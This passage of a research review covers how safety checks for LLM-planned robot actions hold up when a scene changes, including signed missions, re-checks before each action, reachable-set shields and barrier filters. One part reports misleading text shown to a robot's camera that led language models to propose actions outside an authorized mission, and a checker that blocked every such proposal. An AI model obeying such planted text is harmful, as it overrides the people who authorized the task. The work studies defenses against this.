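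During the delivery, the language model may propose any action. A separate program compares each proposal with the signed record and tracks where each piece of information came from. Text that the camera picks up can inform the robot about its surroundings, but it can't change the destination. If Station 101 really is closed, an authorized person has to sign a new mission. A second, independent checker tests whether the action is physically safe, and the robot acts only if the action passes both checks.

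Chepuri and Srivastava first tried 11 unauthorized actions that they had designed to be physically safe. A simple safety checker approved all 11, while the combined system rejected them all and accepted seven legitimate actions.

They then gave misleading text to two language models in 240 trials. The models proposed an action outside the signed mission in 109 of them, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the false instruction in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B did in 86 of 120. Both are small models by late-2026 standards, so these rates may not apply to the strongest planners.

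The perfect rejection rate is not very surprising, because a conventional program can easily tell "Station 103" from a signed "Station 101". But the program can only enforce what the record contains. In an early trial, the mission allowed the robot to return to its base but didn't require a low battery, so the program accepted an unnecessary return. After the researchers added that condition, the program rejected the same action.

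The experiments used no robot or simulator, so they don't test how well the system connects the signed names to real objects and places. Chepuri and Srivastava note that if the robot's location software reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, a correct comparison can still approve an action in the wrong room. Similarly, the signature protects the package's name, but if somebody swaps the package for an identical-looking one and the robot's sensors still recognize it under the old name, every check will pass.

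## Does checking again before each action close the gap?

An obvious remedy for an outdated approval is to check again before each action. Just before the arm moves, the kitchen robot looks at the counter again and tests whether it can still grasp the pot safely. The cook swaps the pot at 20 seconds and the chopping board arrives at 36 seconds, so a check at 39 seconds, one second before the grasp, is late enough to catch either change. Whether it does depends on what the robot observes and which conditions its software tests.

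### Shakey's triangle tables

Roboticists had a version of this remedy more than fifty years ago. *Shakey the Robot* recounts that researchers at SRI in California worked on a mobile robot nicknamed Shakey from 1966 to 1972. A program called STRIPS wrote its plans, and another called PLANEX supervised their execution. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how the two worked together. Work on robot planning had centered on static environments at the time, according to the same researchers' *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (1972).

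STRIPS saved each plan as a triangle table, which lists the conditions for every step and shows where each condition comes from. In one example, the robot is in room R1 and has to fetch a box from room R2. This version of the table leaves out a rule that doors work in both directions.

| | True at the start | Made true by step 1 | Made true by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1: go through door D1 into R2 | Robot is in R1; D1 connects R1 and R2 | | |
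| Before step 2: push the box through D1 into R1 | Box is in R2; D1 connects R1 and R2 | Robot is in R2 | |
| After step 2 | | | Robot is in R1; box is in R1 |

The row for step 2 gives the conditions for pushing the box. The first column gives the conditions for the whole plan, and it includes the box's location even though the robot doesn't need a box to drive through the door. Fikes and colleagues call such a set of conditions a kernel. For any step, the kernel contains every condition that this step and all later ones need but won't make true themselves. If the robot learns that someone has taken the box, PLANEX can detect before step 1 that the plan will fail. A re-check limited to the next action would let the robot drive to R2 before detecting the problem.

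PLANEX could also take advantage of a change. In an imagined task, Shakey plans to push a box under a window and climb on it, but finds another box already there. PLANEX accepts that box and continues with the plan. This flexibility is useful with boxes, but in variant B it would be a mistake to accept any pot that happens to be in the right place.

In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) proposed a general robot-programming language built on the tables, because he thought the reasons for using them still applied after the robot itself was no longer in use. But PLANEX tested its kernels against the robot's stored model of the world, so a missing box made no difference until the robot's sensors had detected that it was gone and the model had changed.

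### Checking again without looking again

Checking again before an action shortens the gap only if the check uses a new observation. Some recent systems check every action but take few or no new observations.

Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a small program that tests each action's preconditions before the robot starts it. For example, to pick something up, the robot must have found the object and must not be holding anything. The program works out the current state by applying the expected effect of each action to the initial state. This takes about 0.008 milliseconds per plan. In a household simulator, the program blocked 206 actions whose preconditions weren't met. For the simplest planner, it raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted by almost 11 percentage points.

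These results are useful, but they concern mistakes in the plan. If the cook takes the pot away after the robot has found it, the program's state still lists the pot as found.

*An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, a system that takes new observations, but not before every action. A language model writes a program for the robot, and VeBot checks it one instruction at a time against the current map and list of detected objects. For example, it tests whether the robot can get to a destination and whether an object is within the arm's reach. After approving an instruction, VeBot updates its data with the expected result before checking the next. VeBot stops checking when it reaches an unmapped area or a choice that depends on something the robot hasn't seen yet. The robot then carries out the approved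 segment and updates its map, and VeBot resumes checking from there.

The length of a segment therefore depends on how much information the robot already has. In an unfamiliar house, VeBot has to stop often for new observations. In a fully mapped kitchen, it could approve the whole errand before the robot moves, and the robot would then grasp the pot without a new check.

VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of 35 simulated tasks with each of five language models, while the comparison methods succeeded on less than 60%. On a real robot in a one-room household setting, it completed 80% to 93% of 15 tasks, depending on the model. Many of the faults it fixes are coding errors, such as a missing parameter. Nie and colleagues mention moving obstacles as a reason for checking during execution, but they leave unexpected changes in dynamic environments to future work.

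### A new route for every action

EvoPlan, which Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) present in *EvoPlan*, comes closer to a true per-action re-check. Before each action, it

1. tests the action's preconditions against its symbolic description of the world,
2. computes a route on the current costmap, a grid showing where obstacles are, and
3. tests that route against limits on speed, clearance and time to collision.

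The robot starts the action only if all three tests pass. Otherwise, the planner makes a new plan from the updated state. An evolutionary search set the limits using recordings of people steering robots along sidewalks. One limit requires at least 0.48 meters of clearance.

The first test is the weakest of the three. After an action, EvoPlan records the effects its planning model predicts and doesn't separately verify them. The route, by contrast, reflects where obstacles are now.

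In a simulated factory with 9 to 15 walking pedestrians, a robot completed all five of its planned routes, four of them without a collision. The one collision happened when the densest group of people kept the robot from finding an acceptable new route in the time allowed. With 10 pedestrians, the robot kept about 1 meter away from everyone and hit nobody, but with 50 it had about 2.5 collisions per run. In these tests, a monitor also kept working while the robot drove, so the results don't isolate the effect of the check before each action.

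When a check fails, the robot needs a new plan. On a physical Jackal robot in an office, the language model took a median of 18 seconds to produce a valid one. The scene can change again during that time, so each action in the new plan also needs a re-check.

### Contracts and remembered scenes

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which attaches a contract to each command it accepts. The contract has guards, which must hold before a particular kind of action, and invariants, which must hold in every state. It also has abort conditions, such as a person being too close, that stop the robot if they become true.

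SafeGate checks guards and abort conditions against a current snapshot before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. "Every state" therefore means only the moments between actions. After any violation, the robot halts and SafeGate rejects all further actions. This prevents a planner from overriding the stop, but it could also leave the robot holding a pot of hot oil.

On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate accepted 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. This benchmark tests only how well SafeGate screens commands before planning. Obi and colleagues also tried the re-checks on a real robot and found the invariants useful. They give no figures for those trials, so we don't know how often the re-checks catch a change.

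All these systems need a person or a model to write down the preconditions. *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that instead learns what a suitable scene looks like. At the start of each subtask, such as "pick up pot", the robot takes a color and depth image and turns it into a graph of objects, their states and their relative positions. It then compares the graph with stored graphs of earlier scenes that were suitable for that subtask.

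If one of the stored graphs is similar enough to the new one, the robot goes ahead. If not, a language model judges whether the scene is suitable for the subtask. If the model approves, the robot stores the new graph for future comparisons. Otherwise, the model explains the problem so that the planner can fix it. In one example, the robot is about to pick up a pot and finds an apple on it. The new plan moves the apple to the counter first.

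Yu and colleagues compared this with a method that checks after each subtask and replans once something has gone wrong. On 150 kitchen scenarios designed to cause failures, checking beforehand raised success from 66.7% to 78.7% and cut the average time from 169 to 143 seconds. The advantage was smaller on an existing set of 100 failure scenarios, where success rose from 67.8% to 72.0%. Every scenario contained a failure, so the results don't directly measure how often checking beforehand would interrupt a robot in a harmless scene.

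### Waiting only before irreversible actions

Taking a new observation before every action can be slow. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* proposes asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), which lets a robot try reversible actions on unconfirmed information but requires it to confirm every precondition of an irreversible action.

The study's main example is a repair at an uncrewed base on the Moon. A power module has failed, and the spare listed in the inventory turns out to be unusable. The only working modules of the right type are in equipment that is switched on, and pulling one out permanently damages its connector. The rover therefore needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive. While it waits, it can remove the failed module, because it can put that one back.

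AKR defines an action as irreversible if no sequence of the robot's reversible actions can restore the earlier state, even if an astronaut could repair the damage later. The only irreversible operations in the lunar missions are removing a module from live equipment and handing over cargo, which locks into place at its destination.

The software labels every fact about the base as true, false or undecided. Only trusted information from before the mission and sensor measurements can settle a fact. The inventory record and the language model's own claims cannot. The rule for starting an action is then:

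- A reversible action may start unless the robot knows that one of its preconditions is false.
- An irreversible action may start only if the robot knows that all its preconditions are true.

If an irreversible action has undecided preconditions, the software looks for the quickest set of measurements that will settle them before any deadline, such as Earth dropping below the horizon. If no such set exists, the robot stops and reports which action it couldn't safely perform.

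### The theorem and the trials

The main theorem concerns every irreversible action a that the robot starts at time t. Whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is,

s_t ⊨ pre(a),

where s_t is the actual state of the base and pre(a) is the set of preconditions.

In the proof, everything the robot treats as known is correct at the start of the mission. After that, only accurate measurements can settle a fact, and an inconclusive measurement leaves it undecided. Facts that the robot hasn't measured again stay correct because nothing else has changed them. So whenever the software treats a precondition as known to be true, it is true.

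To test this, the researchers ran AKR with a search program as the planner and deliberately gave it faulty plans and false inventory entries. They compared it with a fully optimistic rule, which lets any action start unless a precondition is known to be false, and a fully cautious rule, which confirms everything first. A hazardous action is an irreversible action that started with a false precondition. The first results column covers 21,000 simulated trials per rule, all with correct sensor readings. The times come from 27 runs per rule in a more detailed simulation, with a language model as the planner.

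| Rule | Trials with a hazardous action | Median mission time | Median time relative to the fastest run of the same mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 7% | 801 s | 1.13 |
| Cautious | 0 | 1,098 s | 1.50 |
| AKR | 0 | 991 s | 1.10 |

In the last column, a failed run counts as infinitely slow, which is partly why AKR scores slightly better there than the optimistic rule despite its longer median time.

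AKR was as safe as the cautious rule on this measure and usually faster. Across the 58 detailed runs under AKR, the language model proposed an irreversible action with an unconfirmed precondition 19 times on its own, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. AKR held back all 23. Under the optimistic rule, the robot carried out all 21 such proposals, eight of which were hazardous.

Most of the confirmations were quick. Of the 19 sets of measurements that AKR triggered before an irreversible action, 17 consisted of reading one serial plate, which took 5.7 seconds. A second theorem shows that no method that waits for confirmation could have confirmed faster in those 17 cases.

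AKR also tolerated some sensor errors. It started no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with sensor error rates of up to 2%, which is higher than the 0.72% error rate measured on the simulated rover. At an error rate of 10%, hazardous actions occurred in four of 1,000 trials.

However, the mission times exclude calls to the language model, which took a median total of 744 seconds per AKR run. The researchers stopped the mission clock during every call, so deadlines came no closer, much as pedestrians stood still in the paused delivery-robot tests.

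### Why the theorem doesn't carry over to a kitchen

The theorem assumes that nothing outside the robot's control changes between the last telemetry reading and the start of the action. Telemetry here means the status reports that the base's equipment automatically sends the robot before each action. They cover everything that can change by itself, such as a circuit breaker or an overheating battery. In one mission, a battery unit overheated after the robot had replaced a failed module. The plan changed 0.1 seconds after the reading appeared, and the robot completed all three runs of that mission.

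AKR makes a stronger assumption about everything else, that those facts change only when the robot changes them. Once the rover has read a serial plate, it can rely on that reading until it moves the item itself. That is reasonable on an empty base, but in a kitchen the scene can still change between the check and the action. If the robot confirmed at 0 seconds that the pot held cold water, AKR would still count that as known at 40 seconds and wouldn't order a new measurement, even before an irreversible action.

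An engineer could add the pot's contents to the list of things that change by themselves. The robot would then need an instant, reliable reading of the contents before every action, which an ordinary pot can't provide. Alternatively, the software could return a fact to "undecided" after a few seconds, with the time limit based on how quickly people can change that fact. That would force a new measurement, but the existing proof doesn't cover such a rule.

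Sorting actions into reversible and irreversible ones is also harder in a kitchen. Picking something up counts as reversible on the Moon because the rover can put it down again. In the model, a reversible action with a false precondition fails and changes nothing. That isn't true of lifting the pot in variant C, because the chopping board falls and the robot can't undo any injury this causes.

Even the rover dropped items in 10 of 196 pick-and-place actions, and it had no skill for picking anything up from the ground. Five AKR runs failed because an item ended up where the rover couldn't retrieve it. None of these counted as hazardous actions, since picking and placing were classified as reversible.

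If a kitchen engineer classified every action near people as irreversible, AKR would behave much like the cautious rule, which was slower and sometimes got stuck. In 319 simulated trials, the cautious robot used up its planner calls while it was unsure what, if anything, its gripper was holding. It needed an empty gripper to read a serial plate, but it couldn't put an item down without confirming that the surface was free. A robot holding a pot of oil could get stuck in a similar way.

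### Is it the same pot?

In variant B, the counter looks the same before and after the swap. EvoPlan's route would still be clear, and VeBot would still find a pot within reach. The graphs that Yu and colleagues use would match unless the robot could detect that the contents differed. A re-check has to confirm more than the pot's name and position, because the second pot has the same name and position as the first.

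The lunar rover can do better because every item has a machine-readable serial plate. In two missions where the inventory gave the wrong locations for similar-looking items, AKR completed five of six runs. The inventory was already wrong when those missions began, but reading the plates would work equally well if items were swapped later.

That reading can cause a long delay if it comes after the grasp. The rover's wrist camera can detect that the gripper is holding something but can't identify it, so the rover must put the item down, read the plate and pick it up again. In the mission with three exchanged items, these extra steps took about eight minutes, and the median run lasted 1,177 seconds, compared with 412 under the optimistic rule. Checking identity before the grasp would have avoided most of that delay.

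If the kitchen's pots had such plates, a reading at 39 seconds would reveal the cook's swap, but not whether someone had poured hot oil into the original pot. This errand depends on what the pot contains and how hot it is, so a temperature sensor might be more useful than a serial number. The sensor would also let the robot accept a different pot of cold water, much as PLANEX accepted a different box.

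Under the earlier assumption of one random swap per hour, checking again 2 seconds before the grasp would reduce the risk from about 1.1% to 0.06% if the check detected every swap, and to about 0.16% if it detected nine in ten of them. If the two pots look identical to the robot, the risk stays at 1.1% no matter how late it checks.

### The condition nobody listed

The chopping board in variant C is easier to see, but a typical list of preconditions for grasping a pot might require only that the pot be within reach and the gripper be empty. Both are still true when the board is leaning on the pot. The robot could check the list a second before the grasp, with perfect sensors, and still make the board fall.

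An engineer can add the condition that nothing leans on the object. That solves this case but not others, such as a pot standing on the edge of a tablecloth. To cover more hazards, SafeGate has a language model examine the task, the surroundings and the user before planning. If the model finds a danger for which SafeGate has no template, the system prompts a person to write one. But the model does this before the board is there, so it has to predict the problem from a description of a counter where nothing is touching the pot.

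Comparing whole scenes doesn't require anyone to foresee the board. Yu and colleagues calculate similarity as the average of three scores, for the objects, the relations between them and how many relations each object has. Suppose the stored graph contains only a counter and a pot standing on it, and the board then adds one object and two relations. Two of the three objects match, as does one of the three relations. Even if the third score were a perfect 1, the average would be

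(2/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67.

That is below the threshold of 0.85 used in the main experiments, so the language model would examine the scene.

In a cluttered kitchen, the robot might miss the same board. If the stored graph has 20 objects and 20 relations, the first two scores become 20/21 and 20/22, and the third is at least 0.9. The average would be at least 0.92, so the robot would lift the pot without consulting the language model. The graph is supposed to focus on objects relevant to the subtask, which should reduce this problem, but only if the software recognizes that the board is relevant.

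A low score doesn't guarantee the right decision either. The language model has to predict that lifting the pot will make the board fall, and the robots in the *EnvTrap* experiments usually failed to predict this kind of consequence. If the model wrongly approves the scene, the robot stores the graph as suitable. The next time a board leans on the pot, the scene will match that graph and the robot will skip the language model's review.

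### After the action has started

A re-check before the carry can't help in variant A, because the child arrives while the robot is carrying the pot. SafeGate would next test its conditions at 56 seconds, when the carry is over. AKR's theorem applies only when an action starts, and AKR would probably classify the carry as reversible anyway, because the robot can drive back.

In EvoPlan's office trials, a person stepped into the moving robot's path. A separate distance monitor responded, not the check before the action, and the navigation software requested a new route after a median of 0.22 seconds. In the closest case, the measured distance between the robot and the person fell to 2.5 centimeters, but they didn't touch.

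An engineer could make checks more frequent by splitting the 12-second carry into six 2-second moves, with a check before each. But the lunar rover's software took a median of 18.5 seconds to answer a question about a camera image. At that speed, six checks would add 111 seconds, during which the robot would stand in the kitchen holding the pot. And a child running at 3 m/s could still cover 6 meters during a 2-second move.

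## Can a motion be verified against every change that might follow?

Instead of checking more often, a robot can make each check cover more. A stronger check tests a motion against every position that people could reach while it lasts, as well as against the scene in the latest image. In the notation for expired approvals, an ordinary check establishes only that g(a, s_c) = 1. The stronger check requires

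g(a, s) = 1 for every state s that could follow s_c before the action ends.

A motion's approval stays valid throughout the action if the motion was verified against every state the scene could reach. Verifying a whole errand this way is impractical. In the 40 seconds between the snapshot and the grasp, a person walking at 1.6 m/s could cover 64 meters, so they could be anywhere in the kitchen. In half a second, though, they can cover only 0.8 meters. Engineers therefore verify short pieces of motion and make sure the robot always has a verified way to stop.

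### A stop in reserve

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a safety shield of this kind for a robot arm. A neural network trained by trial and error chooses a new target for the arm's joints every 0.2 seconds. The shield works much faster and repeats the following cycle every 0.004 seconds:

1. It takes the next short piece of the intended trajectory, which is the motion toward the network's target.
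2. It adds a failsafe trajectory that brakes the arm to a complete stop along the same path.
3. It calculates the reachable sets of the arm and of the person's body parts until the end of the stop.
4. If the sets never overlap, the arm carries out the piece. If they do, the arm carries out the failsafe trajectory from the last successful test.

To keep the calculation fast, the shield encloses each arm link and body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. The person's capsules grow with time. The 2022 shield assumes that no body part moves faster than 2 m/s. An extended version by Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, uses 1.6 m/s and also allows for sensor delay. In simplified form, a capsule of radius r around a forearm has grown after t seconds to a radius of

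r + e + v(t + d),

where v is the person's maximum speed, e is the largest error in their measured position and d is the longest sensor delay. The test compares the capsules one short interval at a time, so the arm may pass through a place that a hand could reach only later.

Suppose a gripper is moving at 0.8 m/s straight toward a person's hand 1.1 meters away. The robot brakes at 2 m/s². Each cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, which is slow for such a shield but makes the arithmetic easier. The example ignores sensor errors, delays and the size of the hand.

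- The next piece of motion takes 0.1 seconds and moves the gripper 0.08 meters. Braking takes another 0.4 seconds and 0.16 meters, for a total of 0.24 meters in 0.5 seconds.
- In those 0.5 seconds, the hand could move 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 meters.
- Together they could close 1.04 meters. That is less than 1.1 meters, so the gripper carries out the piece.
- If the person does approach at full speed, the distance after 0.1 seconds is 0.86 meters. Another piece followed by a stop would again need 1.04 meters, so the test fails.
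- The robot starts the stop it has already verified. In the remaining 0.4 seconds, the gripper moves 0.16 meters and the hand at most 0.64 meters, which leaves at least 0.06 meters between them.

The second test would fail even if the person stood still, because the gripper's movement would have reduced the distance to 1.02 meters. If the person then moves away, the arm loses little time, because the shield keeps testing and the arm can speed up again as soon as a new piece passes.

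### Why safety carries over from one cycle to the next

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as a safe state. Suppose the arm is at rest or has a verified stop at the start of a cycle. If the new piece and its stop pass the test, the arm can carry out the piece safely and will have a new verified stop when it finishes. If the test fails, the arm uses the old stop, which the shield has already tested against everything the person could do in that time. Either way, the arm stays safe and the same reasoning applies to the next cycle.

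The proof doesn't depend on how good the neural network is. Even if a language model chose the targets from a 40-second-old snapshot, the arm would still stop before anyone reached it. RoboGuard's theorem also holds for any planner, but it covers rules written from a map, whereas this proof covers where people could be while the arm is moving.

In simulation, Thumm and Althoff replayed the recorded movements of a person who walks up to a table and uses a wrench. About 20% of episodes without the shield ended with the moving robot hitting the person, compared with none with the shield. Both versions reached their targets about 65% of the time. In about 10% of the shielded episodes, the simulated person walked into the stationary robot. These contacts count as safe because the shield guarantees only that the robot will be at rest before anyone touches it.

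### Longer horizons and slower robots

The longer a robot needs before it can start braking, the more movement it has to allow for and the slower it must go. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) turns the protective separation distance into a limit on the robot's speed. For a person 1.5 meters away who could approach at 1.6 m/s, and a robot that brakes at 2 m/s², the highest safe speed v satisfies

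1.6(δ + v/2) + vδ + v²/4 = 1.5,

where δ is the time from the observation to the start of braking. The first term is the person's movement and the other two are the robot's.

| Time before braking can start | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 0.004 s | 1.32 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 1.13 m/s |
| 0.25 s | 0.87 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.49 m/s |
| 0.94 s or more | 0 |

A robot that needed a full second to check each motion couldn't move at all with someone this close.

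Even a fast shield can waste a lot of time if it stops the robot whenever contact is possible. Thumm and colleagues therefore let the arm keep moving if any possible contact would have too little energy to cause injury. The permitted energy depends on the body part, the shape of the robot part and whether the robot could clamp the person against something. For a hand hit by an edge, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away but only 0.02 joules if it can't.

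A simulation used recordings of six people doing five tasks at a table to estimate how far the arm would have moved along its path. Stopping whenever anyone came within 1.17 meters of the robot's base allowed 6.8% of the movement of an unrestricted robot. Stopping at the last moment, as in the 2022 method, allowed 59.2%, and the version with energy limits allowed 92.6% with a blunt gripper. The robot was stationary during the recordings, so people couldn't react to its movement, but trials with a moving arm gave similar figures of 55.9% for the 2022 method and 93.7% for the version with energy limits.

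The energy limits concern injuries from impact. A gentle bump could satisfy them and still tip a pot of hot oil over someone's hand.

### From single targets to action chunks

A vision-language-action model produces movements in chunks. If a shield treated each movement as a separate target, the arm would repeatedly slow down or skip some of them. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, 2025) instead join the movements into one smooth path and verify the robot's motion along it. If a person comes too close, the robot brakes but stays on the path. The model receives images and joint positions but not the arm's speed, so braking doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs.

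The experiments used a real arm that sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. The policies were a diffusion model and SmolVLA, which was tested only on taking blocks. With 30 trials per task and policy, the average success rate was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. The filter prevented every violation of the safety limits, whereas each unfiltered trial contained at least one. A violation means that a person could have reached the robot while it was moving too fast, whether or not they touched it.

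Braking along a fixed path works well when a person is in the way, because people usually move. If someone puts a box in the way, the robot just stops in front of it. Römer and colleagues leave planning around stationary or nearly stationary obstacles to future work.

### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

These shields follow the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A high-performance controller that is not fully trusted normally runs the machine. A simple safe controller can take over, for example to stop it. A safety monitor determines when to switch. In the arm shield, the neural network is the untrusted controller, braking is the safe one, and the reachable-set test is the monitor.

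Nesti and colleagues tested the architecture on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. They ran the neural network and the safety functions in isolated parts of the same computer, so that a fault or an attack in one part would not spread to the other. The safe controller can also take over if the network's output arrives late. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems too complex to verify completely, with the learned controller in charge only while the conditions for its safe use hold.

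Simplex alone doesn't solve the problem of an outdated plan, because its protection depends on what the monitor tests. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) proved that their monitor keeps a ground robot within a set distance of its planned route, and they extended the proof to the machine code. But they define safety as following the route and assume the planner has chosen a safe one. If a child stepped onto a route that was clear when checked, the robot could hit the child and the theorem would still hold.

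### Steering around a moving hazard

Some filters change the robot's path instead of stopping it. Many of them use a control barrier function, h, which measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive when the robot is clear of the hazard and zero at the limit. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, give the general rule, which in its simplest form is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

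where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as the robot gets closer. With α = 10 per second, the robot may approach at 1 m/s when it has 10 centimeters of margin and at 0.1 m/s when it has 1 centimeter. If it always obeys the rule, the margin is at least h(0)e^(−αt) after t seconds and never reaches zero. At each control step, the filter makes the smallest change to the robot's command that satisfies the inequality.

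Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, applied this method to π0.5. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names an object the robot should avoid. A detector finds the object, and a depth camera provides the data to fit an ellipsoid around it. The filter places five more ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm, because the forearm can knock over a glass while the gripper reaches for a dish. Every 0.25 seconds, the software updates the hazard's position by tracking points in the camera image.

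The benchmark has a stationary hazard and five kinds of moving hazard, including one that moves in a small circle and one that repeatedly sweeps 30 centimeters. The moving hazards travel at 5 centimeters per second. A collision means something moved the hazard more than 1 millimeter from where it should have been. The averages below are from 624 episodes per method in each condition.

| Method | Collision | Task success | Success without a collision |
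|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| OSCBF | 49.0% | 65.2% | 41.9% |
| New filter | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

AEGIS protects only the end of the arm and uses the hazard's initial position throughout. OSCBF covers the arm with spheres and adjusts the motor torques. The new filter had significantly fewer collisions than either, but its advantage over AEGIS in safe success was not statistically significant. The comparison with OSCBF depends on how each method models the robot and the hazard. When Agarwal and Raghunathan enclosed the hazard in a sphere instead of an ellipsoid, OSCBF's results did not differ significantly from the new filter's in the one condition tested.

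A small physical robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

In a separate simulation, the filter provided 82.1% of its usual reduction in collisions when the hazard was 2.5 centimeters from the position the filter was using, but only 27.6% when it was 5 centimeters away. A hazard moving at the benchmark's speed travels 5 centimeters in one second, so the filter would lose most of its benefit if it used a position that was one second old.

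### When the barrier fails

Agarwal and Raghunathan don't claim that the complete system guarantees safety around moving hazards. The barrier proof requires a stationary hazard, exact measurements and a solution at every step, and the filter doesn't account for the hazard's speed between updates. In 0.25 seconds, an object in the benchmark moves about 1 centimeter, but a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 40 centimeters. If no command satisfies the constraints, the filter lets the robot execute the model's original command, whereas the arm shield would use its verified stop.

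The filter can also guard the wrong object, and accurate tracking doesn't correct that mistake. In six of the 624 episodes in one condition, the vision-language model used a plausible but incorrect name for the hazard, so the filter guarded a different object.

Another drawback of steering is that it can take the robot to places that were rare in its training data. On the block-sorting task, Römer and colleagues achieved 80% success by braking along the path but only 43% with a barrier-function filter, because the policy often failed to recover after the filter steered it. Huang and colleagues address this by training models on demonstrations that complete the same task along different routes. In their trials on a real arm with obstacles in the way, success without a collision rose from 0% for the original models to as much as 90%.

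### Faster people and people the robot can't see

Guarantees based on reachable sets also depend on assumptions, including people's maximum speed. In the worked cycle, the gripper needed 1.04 meters of clearance to execute another piece of its motion and stop. For a child running at 3 m/s, it would need 3 × 0.5 + 0.24 = 1.74 meters. An engineer can use the higher speed in the calculation, but the robot will then brake much more often.

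A sensor delay is acceptable if it has a known upper limit. At 1.6 m/s, each extra 0.1 seconds adds 0.16 meters to the person's reachable set. Failing to detect a person is worse, because the calculation includes no reachable set for them. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in their experiments, which most kitchens don't have. They note that laser scanners or depth cameras could replace it, but the proof still needs a limit on the measurement error.

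Someone may also be hidden behind a door or a refrigerator. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) addressed this problem for self-driving cars in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*. Their software finds the relevant edges of the area the car can see and assumes that a vehicle could be just beyond each one, at any position, direction and speed within set limits. It then calculates that vehicle's reachable set and checks whether the car will still have a failsafe maneuver. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) uses similar predictions about hidden moving obstacles in a filter that can adjust any controller's commands.

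A kitchen robot could treat a doorway the same way. Suppose it is heading toward a blind doorway 1 meter away and needs 0.1 seconds before it can start braking at 2 m/s². Its highest safe speed would be about 0.77 m/s if a hidden person might walk out at 1.6 m/s, and about 0.41 m/s if they might run out at 3 m/s. The robot would have to slow down every time it approached the doorway, even when nobody was there.

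### Is it safe to stop?

The induction proof requires that the arm can stop and remain safely at rest. This requirement is reasonable for an empty gripper but not always for a robot carrying something. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) point out that abrupt braking can itself cause a dangerous spill. Their controller calculates the fastest stop that won't spill the liquid, and they demonstrated it on a real arm.

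A gentler stop generally takes longer, so the robot has to start it earlier. If the gripper in the worked cycle could brake at only 1 m/s² without spilling, it would need 0.8 seconds to stop instead of 0.4. The distance needed to execute another piece and then stop would rise from 1.04 to 1.84 meters, or 3.1 meters for the running child. Even after stopping without a spill, the robot would still be holding hot oil within the child's reach.

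Walking robots can't simply switch off their motors either. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* defines the safe state as standing still in balance, since a humanoid without power would collapse. Whether the robot can reach that state depends on what it is doing when the stop begins. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts whether the robot could stop from its current state without falling or hitting something. This prediction can be wrong, whereas the arm shield calculates the stop and tests it.

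### Which kitchen accidents would this prevent?

Variant A, in which the child walks into the robot's path, is close to the situation these shields address. The robot needs sensors that detect the child, a high enough assumed maximum speed for the child, and a model of its own shape that includes the pot. It doesn't need to know in advance that the child will arrive at 50 seconds. The pot in this variant holds cold water, so a spill would be a nuisance but wouldn't cause a serious burn. The robot also has to drive while carrying the pot, and Thumm and colleagues leave mobile robots with arms to future work.

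In variant B, the reachable sets describe where people and robot parts could be, but not what a pot contains, so the arm can lift the hot oil along a path that passes every test. An engineer could extend the idea by treating the contents as unknown whenever someone might have touched the pot since the last reliable measurement. The robot would then have to handle every such pot as if it held hot oil, keeping it level and away from people. That would prevent some accidents but make many ordinary errands slow or impossible.

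In variant C, the chopping board stays still until the robot moves the pot supporting it. A test of where people could go doesn't predict that the board will fall, and the failsafe trajectory might begin only after the board has started to tip. Even if a barrier filter identified the board as a hazard and kept the arm from touching it, the filter could still let the gripper take the pot out from under the board.

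## Can continuous monitoring replace verifying plans up front?

A runtime monitor keeps testing conditions while the robot acts and can intervene when one fails. It could therefore detect the child in variant A, who appears six seconds into the carry, after every earlier check has finished. The plan checker's approval is based only on the kitchen at 0 seconds. If a monitor works well enough, checking the plan beforehand may seem unnecessary.

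### How long a monitor takes to react

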